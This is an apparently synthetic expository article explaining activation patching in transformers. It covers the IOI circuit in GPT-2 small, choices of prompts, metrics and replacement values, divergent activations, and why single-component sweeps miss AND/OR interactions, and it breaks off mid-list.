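# Limits of activation patching for localising distributed failures in neural networks

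## What activation patching does and what a distributed failure is

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves the numbers that an internal part produces, and inserts them into a run on a different input. If the output of the second run changes, that part carries something the output depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains the behaviour of trained networks through their components. Much of its practical appeal is that a developer who knows which component produces an error can try to correct only that component.

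A failure is distributed when its cause lies across several components, so that none of them accounts for it alone. Activation patching can still help in such cases, but researchers usually patch one component at a time. This can miss some of the components involved and overrate others, and the results can change with the experimental setup.

### How a transformer builds its output

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and every layer adds something to them. For a single token position, the update that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in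 *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give for layer l is:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention adds and m(l) is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds. Researchers call the vector h the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, reads mostly from those with high weight, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, 144 in all, and the outputs of the heads in a layer are summed. An MLP block processes each position separately, using units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is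 as the next token.

A component here is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a whole layer. Because components add their outputs to a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution without changing the other terms in that layer. But later layers take the altered sum as input, so their contributions change too. A patch's effect on the output therefore combines the component's direct effect with the effects of those later changes.

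### Three runs and a ratio

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three passes through the model. In the working run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations, the values that each component produces. In the failing run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt and lets the model compute everything after it. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the component matters for that answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every head or every layer to map the effects across the model.

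Much of the literature calls the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted". The Colosseum prompt is "failing" only in the sense that the model does not answer "Paris"; its actual answer, "Rome", is correct. Pairs like this one show how a model produces correct behaviour. To study a real fault, the researcher needs a prompt on which the model errs and a closely matched one on which it does not.

Copying activations from the working run into the failing run is called denoising. Researchers also copy them in the other direction, which is called noising, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

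The usual way to report a denoising result is as recovery, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

R = (patched − failing) / (working − failing)

Each term is the value of some metric in that run, often the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose "Paris" minus "Rome" is +4 in the working run and −4 in the failing run, and patching one head raises it from −4 to −2. Then R = (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. The head closes a quarter of the gap, although the model still answers "Rome". An R of 0 means that the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the working-run score. R is negative when the patch pushes the output further from the right answer. Researchers also use the ratio on models quite different from those they devised it for. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language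 Models* (2026) applies it, as a percentage and with probabilities in place of logits, to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

Ablation, an older and less precise method than patching, removes a component's information to see how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred the average because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the typical activation as a constant background. Both methods remove everything the component was carrying about the particular input. Patching changes only what differs between two prompts, so the researcher can choose what to look for. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt about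 the Colosseum. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it deals with the landmark. However, patching does not detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

*PatchBench* (2026) uses "activation patching" differently, to mean steering methods. These add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and need not locate anything.

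### Where the method came from

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. A drug may act on a disease directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches for which patients take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 made "he" 0.14 times as likely as "she"; with "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change flows through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They found that a small part of the network carried much of the gender bias, and that some components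 amplified one another's effects. The question of how far single components can explain a behaviour therefore dates from the method's first use on language models.

Meng and colleagues applied activation patching to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, for example "Space Needle", until the model lost the answer "Seattle", and then restored the original residual stream at one position and one layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. They then rewrote individual facts by changing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP block, which linked locating facts to editing them, and much later work has had to examine that link. In the same year, Wang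 and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a component's activation only along chosen connections to other components, and used it to analyse a whole behaviour.

### The running example: who received the drink

That behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The subject, "John", occurs twice, and the indirect object, "Mary", occurs once. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the indirect object and gave it a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

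| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one and signal the repetition by that route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, use the signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
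| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

Researchers label each head by layer and number, both counted from zero. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the negative name movers are 10.7 and 11.10. The 26 heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a behaviour. With every other head ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. The account covers only one small model on templated sentences and leaves the MLP blocks mostly unexamined. The circuit remains the most convenient example because researchers can check new methods against it. For a patching experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives an equally natural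 sentence whose correct ending is "John".

GPT-2 small also gets the task wrong on its own, though how often depends on what counts as wrong. Errors are rare when the model only has to choose between the two names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) collected 640 in 60,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues caused more errors by mentioning the indirect object a second time, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the subject 23.4% of the time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model continue freely and counted every first word other than the right name as a failure. On their 300 prompts, it failed 93.3% of the time when the object changing hands was "the keys" and 7.5% of the time otherwise. Some of these failures may be reasonable continuations that do not begin with a name, so the figures are not direct evidence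 about the circuit that picks one name over the other.

### Four ways a failure can be distributed

In the simplest case, a distributed failure is a sum of small contributions. If ten heads each supply a tenth of the logit difference missing from the failing run, patching any one of them gives a recovery of 0.1, and an analyst who ignores everything below 0.2 will discard all ten. Heimersheim and Nanda think language models normally work something like this, with many components contributing and no single one determining the outcome.

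Wang and colleagues illustrate a different case, redundancy, with a toy model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to answer correctly. Removing either circuit alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. The backup name movers are a real but less clear-cut example. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

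Other components work only in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the failing run contains neither word, restoring only the head's output does not recover "Prize", because the neuron also needs "Peace".

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, formalise these three structures as logic gates. Components that feed a common receiver form an ADDER gate if their effects sum, an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate if the receiver needs them all. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates linked paths for different functions that the task required. The gates describe working behaviour,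 and AND and OR swap when describing what causes a failure. If the right answer needs both A and B, a fault in either causes a failure, and when both are faulty, both must be repaired. If either A or B is enough, the model fails only when both are faulty, and repairing one is sufficient.

Finally, the cause may differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of the failures come entirely from component A and the other half entirely from component B. Patching either component then gives a recovery of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. The averages would be the same if A and B each contributed half of the failure on every prompt. Distinguishing the two cases requires the results for individual prompts. Repairing A alone would fix half of the failures in the first case, but only weaken all of them in the second.

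There is good evidence that circuits vary in this way when the model succeeds. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate IOI circuit for each prompt that a model answers correctly. The circuits cluster by prompt format, with a clear split between prompts that mention the subject first and prompts that mention the indirect object first. The evidence for failures is thinner. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), language models with frozen weights received small learned prompts, each trained for one operation, such as shifting a string of digits. Applying two operations in separate calls succeeded 88.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but mean accuracy was at most 7.6% when both prompts were in a single call. Replacing and removing activations revealed no shared failure mechanism. The cause may vary from case to case, or the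 experiments may have missed a common cause.

Real behaviours can combine several of these structures. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama models follow an instruction to write in capital letters. Ablating a fairly small set of neurons early in the network made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The effects of later neurons were closer to additive.

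Researchers now also assign the label "distributed" from patching scores. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which studies answers that change when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning, calls a model's failures localised if patching recovery exceeds 0.5. If recovery is below 0.1, it calls them distributed when attention heads have the larger causal role and entangled when MLP blocks do. Recovery was 71.7% for Llama-3-8B and 5.0% for Mistral-7B. These thresholds are useful for sorting models, but they define a distributed failure by patching's inability to repair it. On a different task, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) also found no decisive layer in Mistral 7B or LLaMA-2 13B. It concluded, more cautiously, that the results would have looked the same if there were a localised cause that the patches failed to detect.

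### Three meanings of "where"

A researcher locating a failure may want to know where the faulty signal passes, where it originates, or where a repair would work. Patching gives the most direct evidence about where a signal passes. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation saved from the working run already contains the effects of everything upstream of it, so a patch can restore the answer at a component that merely relays it. For example, replacing the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer gives a recovery of 1 for any next-word prediction, though nothing originates there. In the IOI example, the name movers write "Mary" to the output in layers 9 and 10, but the information that "John" is a repeated name enters much earlier, at the second "John".

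Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish components that relay a signal from those where it originates by comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned version. In some tests they copied activations from the tuned model into the base model. In others they copied the weights of individual components, reasoning that whatever training had added must be in the weights. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly neurons in the early layers, with little overlap. Ablating a few of the top-ranked heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it, as one would expect if they were relays. "Origin" here means only the place where two particular sets of weights differ in a way that affects the behaviour. The method also requires a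 second model that already behaves well.

The best place to repair a failure can also differ from the place where patching locates it. In the same model, adding an instruction vector to the residual stream restored the behaviour best in the middle-to-late layers, well after the early neurons that weight patching had identified. Changing a component that closely tracks a failure may not fix it either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, to search GPT-2 small for signs of failure on the IOI task. The strongest sign was a feature in the residual stream entering layer 8 that responded to "the keys"; it was active in 42 of the 61 failed trials and 3 of the 239 successful ones. Removing it from the 45 prompts about keys lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%.

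## Choosing the prompts, the metric and the replacement activation

Before patching, a researcher has to decide which prompts to compare, how to score the output and what to insert in place of the original activation. These decisions can make the same cause look concentrated in one experiment and distributed in another.

### Pairing failing and working prompts

The definition of the failure comes first, because the choice of working prompt depends on it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the model fails when it uses a word it was instructed not to use. The experiments copy activations from a baseline prompt into the prompt with the instruction, one layer at a time, and measure the probability of the forbidden word. They cover 250 prompts, half of them failures and half successes where both were available. The two versions of a prompt differ in whether the instruction is present, so patching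 between them traces the effect of the instruction, whether or not the model obeys it. Finding what goes wrong in the failures therefore requires comparing them with the successes.

Several working prompts may be equally plausible, and each traces something different. For the IOI sentence about Mary and John, Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish contrasts like these:

| Names in the altered prompt | Correct ending | What patching traces |
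|---|---|---|
| Alice and John … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The identity of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All the components relevant to the task |

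The choice of which names to change can determine whether patching finds a known component. Patching single heads missed most of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every combination of methods found all three when they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead. A component's absence from one patching map is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in a failure. For the failures on "the keys" that Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded, the obvious contrast, the same sentence with another object, would miss any component that processes the names identically in both sentences.

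One remedy is to use more than one contrast. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the symbol that marks the correct option or the option's content. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count the letters in a word, changes the word, the letter or both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration because they help narrow down what each component tracks. They recommend a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit, varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

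### Prompts of different lengths

A patch normally copies an activation to the same token position in the other run. If one prompt has an extra token near the beginning, every later token shifts by one position, and the patch inserts one token's activation at another token's position.

The simplest solution is to keep only pairs of equal length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, patches prompts that contain replaced or misspelled words but leaves out those with missing words or added distractors. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compares prompts about real drugs with versions that contain invented names. It keeps a set of four versions only if they all have the same length and the measured probability is more than 0.1 higher for the real drug than for the fully invented one, which left 168 sets. Filters like these are reasonable, but the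 results apply only to the cases that pass. If a model fails mainly when words are missing, an equal-length filter removes the failures the researcher wants to explain.

Padding the shorter prompt keeps more cases but can change the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) therefore discards samples whose absolute logit difference exceeds 5 after padding. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead finds the same section markers, such as "TASK" and "CONSTRAINT", in both prompts and interpolates the positions between them. This matches regions of text, though not necessarily individual words. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) follows both prompts with the same fixed response and patches only positions within that response.

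Researchers can also ignore positions and add up a component's effects over the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this can distort the results. If a connection between two components has an effect of +5 at one token and −5 at another, the sum is zero and the connection seems irrelevant. A connection with small effects at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. When Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using a fast approximation to patching, allowing effects to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

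One way to compare prompts whose parts differ in length is to use a schema, which labels stretches of text by their role. In prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although they differ in length. Circuits built on schemas reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. Effects can still cancel within a labelled stretch, because the method sums them there.

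### Scoring the output

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that sum, so a partial contribution shows up as a partial effect. The metric also ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally. Its main weakness is that it can rise when the right answer has gained nothing. The failing run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit, which increases the difference. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

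Probability is easier to understand but distorts small contributions. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. If ten heads each supplied a tenth of a rise in logit difference from −4 to +4, and the two names were the only possible outputs, switching the metric to probability would cut each head's recovery from 0.1 to about 0.02.

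Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's failing runs, the original indirect object had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect. The same head passed when they used logit difference. The metric also mattered for factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

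Some failures have no single right or wrong token. In such cases a researcher can compare the full output distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If P is the working run's distribution, recovery becomes

R = 1 − D(P ‖ patched) / D(P ‖ failing)

Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to the failure. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* reports a KL recovery of 16.2% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B after patching two groups of tokens together. A reader cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the remaining gap concerns the behaviour and how much is incidental wording.

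Counting how often a patch flips the answer comes closest to measuring what a user cares about. It suits a final check of a proposed circuit or repair, but it misses contributions too small to change the answer on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several metrics for every patch, because running the model takes most of the computing time.

### Noise, averages and optimal constants

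Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the subject's tokens. This method needs no second prompt, but the result is sensitive to the amount of noise. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping in similar tokens, as in the Colosseum prompt, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The factual recall experiments used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. Token replacement gave no prominent peak, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times as high. Restoring five blocks together also gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The same model and the same kind of facts could thus suggest either concentrated storage or weak, scattered effects, depending on the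 method. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

On IOI, the two methods also picked out different heads, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the circuit itself. On normal prompts, the name movers' average attention weight on the indirect object was 0.58. Under noise it was 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers, gave a recovery of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and recommended token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

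The same problem arises in ablation, where the researcher wants to know how much a model depends on a component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement value can worsen the model's performance. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. If a head's output normally indicates which name occurs twice, a value from another prompt can indicate the wrong name, and a zero may be a signal that later components have never received.

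To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference and E averages over prompts. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and each of them does at least as much damage as a*. Any additional damage from zero, mean or random-prompt ablation must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured how much there was for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task:

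| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random task prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over prompts with other names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Value from the same sentence with other names (matched prompt) | 1 | 88.9% |
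| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about 90% of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. Matched prompts did much better, which supports the usual advice to use them. But they require sentences that line up token by token, which may be difficult or impossible to construct for broad behaviours.

Using optimal constants as the replacement can also change how distributed a cause appears. Li and Janson repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. For windows of five attention layers at the final token, the highest recovery rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Noise had made a fairly concentrated effect look diffuse here, but it had the opposite effect for the MLP blocks in Zhang and Nanda's experiments, so there is no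 simple way to correct for it.

A researcher must train a constant for each component, and train new ones when ablating a different combination. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean activation and allows up to 1,000 training steps. The choice of L needs particular care when studying a failure. Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the original model's own output, errors included, whereas *MIB* uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data. On failing prompts, a constant trained towards the correct answers could partly repair the model, and the experiment would then mix the effect of removing a component with the effect of the repair.

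### Activations that no input produces

Spoofing is part of a wider problem, which is that a patch can put the network into a state that no input would produce. The network's behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Patching part of a vector, such as a single neuron, can create an activation that the model never produces. Suppose that two numbers in a layer always form a point within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and therefore outside that region. Replacing a head's entire output inserts a value that the model did compute for some prompt. But the other components still carry values from a different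 prompt, and the combination may never occur in a normal run.

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three other interventions. One adds the difference between two average activations, and another replaces the original activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the directions in activation space that carry a chosen variable and swaps only the values along them. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

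Some divergence is harmless. If a layer multiplies its input h by weights W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h does not change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, Grant and colleagues treat v as harmless to a claim about a computation ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x under study. The same v may still invalidate a claim about the steps inside ψ.

Harmful divergence activates so-called hidden pathways. In one toy network, three units each output zero unless their input is positive, and the network answers A when the sum of their outputs exceeds zero. The third unit is silent on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to a B activation changes the answer to A, as expected, but in one of the two B cases the third unit alone produces the change. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses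 to recognise A on natural inputs.

A divergent patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the toy network, the patched activation produces A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when that value is higher. Without the patch, no context value below 1 would produce C. Testing the patch in only a few contexts could easily miss this.

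To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the patched activation ĥ and this average c:

L = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A modified version applies the penalty only along the directions that carry the variables, and can replace the usual DAS objective. On synthetic data with ten classes, it reduced divergence along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

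However, a researcher must then know the relevant variables in advance and find natural examples with the right combination of values. For an unexplained failure, the researcher is often still trying to discover those variables. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model contained few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. They tested the modified loss, which reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, only on simple synthetic problems. Even a small remaining divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

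An ordinary patch has no directions to train, but a researcher can still measure its divergence. Grant and colleagues suggest comparing the patched activation with its nearest natural neighbours, isolating the part that their normal variation does not explain, and testing whether that part affects the output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, offers a simpler check for reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. The software flags patched activations that lie unusually far from natural ones, and labels them harmful if their effect is large and harmless if it is small. This helps find suspicious patches, but a large effect may come from the real cause rather than the divergence, and a divergence that has little effect in one context may still matter in another.

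### What to record before looking at results

With so many reasonable options, an analyst can keep adjusting the set-up until a clear pattern appears. Fixing the choices in advance limits this. The organisers of a 2025 competition on locating circuits assigned every prompt its counterpart beforehand, so that all entries faced the same comparison (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). A single research team can do the same for its failing prompts, and can also choose a second contrast to run regardless of the first result. It should also write down what counts as a failure, the token at which it will score the output, and the rules for discarding pairs. Reporting how many failures those rules remove lets readers judge whether the remaining cases are typical.

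The record should state the main metric, the replacement value and any settings behind it (such as the noise level), and the threshold for calling a component important. Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations works when a few heads stand out, but if more than a fifth of the heads contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, no head would pass it. As a basic check on the code, *Semantic Gravity Wells* confirms that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability exactly. Grant and colleagues also recommend recording how far each intervention moves activations from their natural range in ways that could affect the output, and whether its effect holds in other contexts.

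## Reading results from one component at a time

After choosing the prompts and the metric, most researchers run a sweep, patching one component at a time until each has a score. Each score measures the effect of patching that component alone while the rest of the model processes a fixed prompt, which is the failing prompt in a denoising sweep and the working prompt in a noising sweep. The same component can score very differently in the two sweeps.

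Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. For someone tracing a failure, denoising bears more directly on repair, because it shows whether correcting one component would be enough. Noising, which most methods for finding circuits use, shows which components the successful run needs.

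### Three mechanisms behind the same two scores

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the working run and −1 in the failing run, a gap of 5. Very different mechanisms could produce these two numbers.

In the additive case, ten components each contribute 0.5 to the logit difference. Denoising one of them raises the difference from −1 to −0.5, which recovers 10% of the gap but leaves the wrong answer ranked higher. Denoising a second produces a tie, and a third raises the difference to +0.5, so the correct answer ranks higher. Noising one component lowers the difference from +4 to +3.5, which is also 10% of the gap, so both directions give the same effect size.

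Counting flipped answers would hide this agreement by giving all ten components a score of zero. If the researcher left earlier patches in place, the third would flip the answer and seem solely responsible, although it contributes no more than the others. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors. The number of patches needed to flip the answer also depends on the direction of patching. Three denoising patches correct the answer, but breaking it takes nine noising patches because the working run starts further from zero.

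In the OR case, components A and B both carry the right signal in the working run and neither carries it in the failing run. The model answers correctly if at least one of them has it. Noising either one alone changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, so a sweep that noises one component at a time would miss both. Noising them together would lower the score to −1. Denoising either one restores the full +4. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and argues that tests based on single removals systematically miss such causes.

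In the AND case, the model answers correctly only if A and B both carry their signals. Noising either one lowers the score from +4 to −1, so a noising sweep finds both. Denoising either one alone leaves the score at −1, because the other is still faulty. An analyst who looked only at the denoising results would conclude that neither component contributed to the failure, even though repairing both would fix it completely.

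The components' denoising recoveries add up to 1 in the additive case, 2 in the OR case and 0 in the AND case. A total far from 1 therefore suggests that their effects are not additive, but it does not identify the mechanism. For example, the total would also be 2 if one component merely relayed the signal of an earlier one, because patching either would recover the whole gap.

These blind spots arise only when both inputs differ between the two runs. If the failing prompt disturbed A but left B intact, denoising A would complete the AND gate and show the full effect. When both words in the "Nobel Peace" example are replaced with random ones, noising detects the attention head, the neuron and both input words, while denoising detects only the neuron. If only "Nobel" changes, restoring the head is enough to bring back "Prize". Narrow contrasts make denoising more sensitive and noising less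 so, which is another reason to use them for exploration, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

### Which gates each direction recovers

Chen and colleagues state the pattern as a corollary about gates whose receiver feeds the output directly. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on locating mechanisms in models still being trained, explains this by the starting state. In noising, every input starts switched on, and switching one off disables an AND gate but not an OR gate. In denoising, every input starts switched off, and switching one on activates an OR gate but not an AND gate.

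Some search methods recover part of a gate they cannot recover completely, because they leave earlier changes in place. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced one such method, ACDC. It works backwards from the output and permanently removes each connection whose removal makes little difference. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with an OR gate, built as

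1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the outputs of two heads, each 0 or 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. ACDC removed the first head it tried, since the second was enough, and then had to keep the second. The order of the search alone decided which head ended up in the circuit. A method that scores heads by their gradients found neither. An analyst using ACDC on a real model could therefore credit one of two equivalent components purely by accident.

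To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues run the same search with noising and with denoising. They assign connections that only noising finds to AND gates, connections that only denoising finds to OR gates, and connections that both find to ADDER gates. They checked these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little damage.

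The labels are only reliable if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If the noising search returns many more, some additive connections will appear only in its results and be mislabelled as parts of AND gates. If the denoising search returns more, some additive connections will be mislabelled as parts of OR gates. Even with equal numbers, a weak additive connection near the cut-off could appear in only one of the lists.

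Removing the combined circuits hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits left out fewer of the relevant connections. But they were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

The corollary also does not cover gates that feed other gates. Suppose the model answers correctly if A and B both work, or if C and D both work. Noising A alone has no effect because C and D still produce the answer, and denoising A alone has no effect because B is still faulty. All four components score zero in both sweeps, so a researcher would have to patch several at once to find them.

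Mueller points to another reason why a relevant component can score zero. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, an early component in a network can influence a later one that the output depends on, without changing the output itself.

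One remedy is to measure the effect on the later component instead. Mueller did this in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature in this model that helps continue numbered lists, but had not found what feeds into it. Using that feature's activation as the metric, Mueller found a chain of earlier features. Some responded to particular numbers, later ones to sequences of numbers, and even later ones to increasing sequences. But this approach also picks up many features that explain little about the behaviour, such as one that responded to numbers inside citations.

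### The interaction term

Real components are rarely perfect gates, so a researcher needs a measure of how far the two directions disagree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive one from causal mediation analysis. It uses the metric from four runs:

- W, the working run
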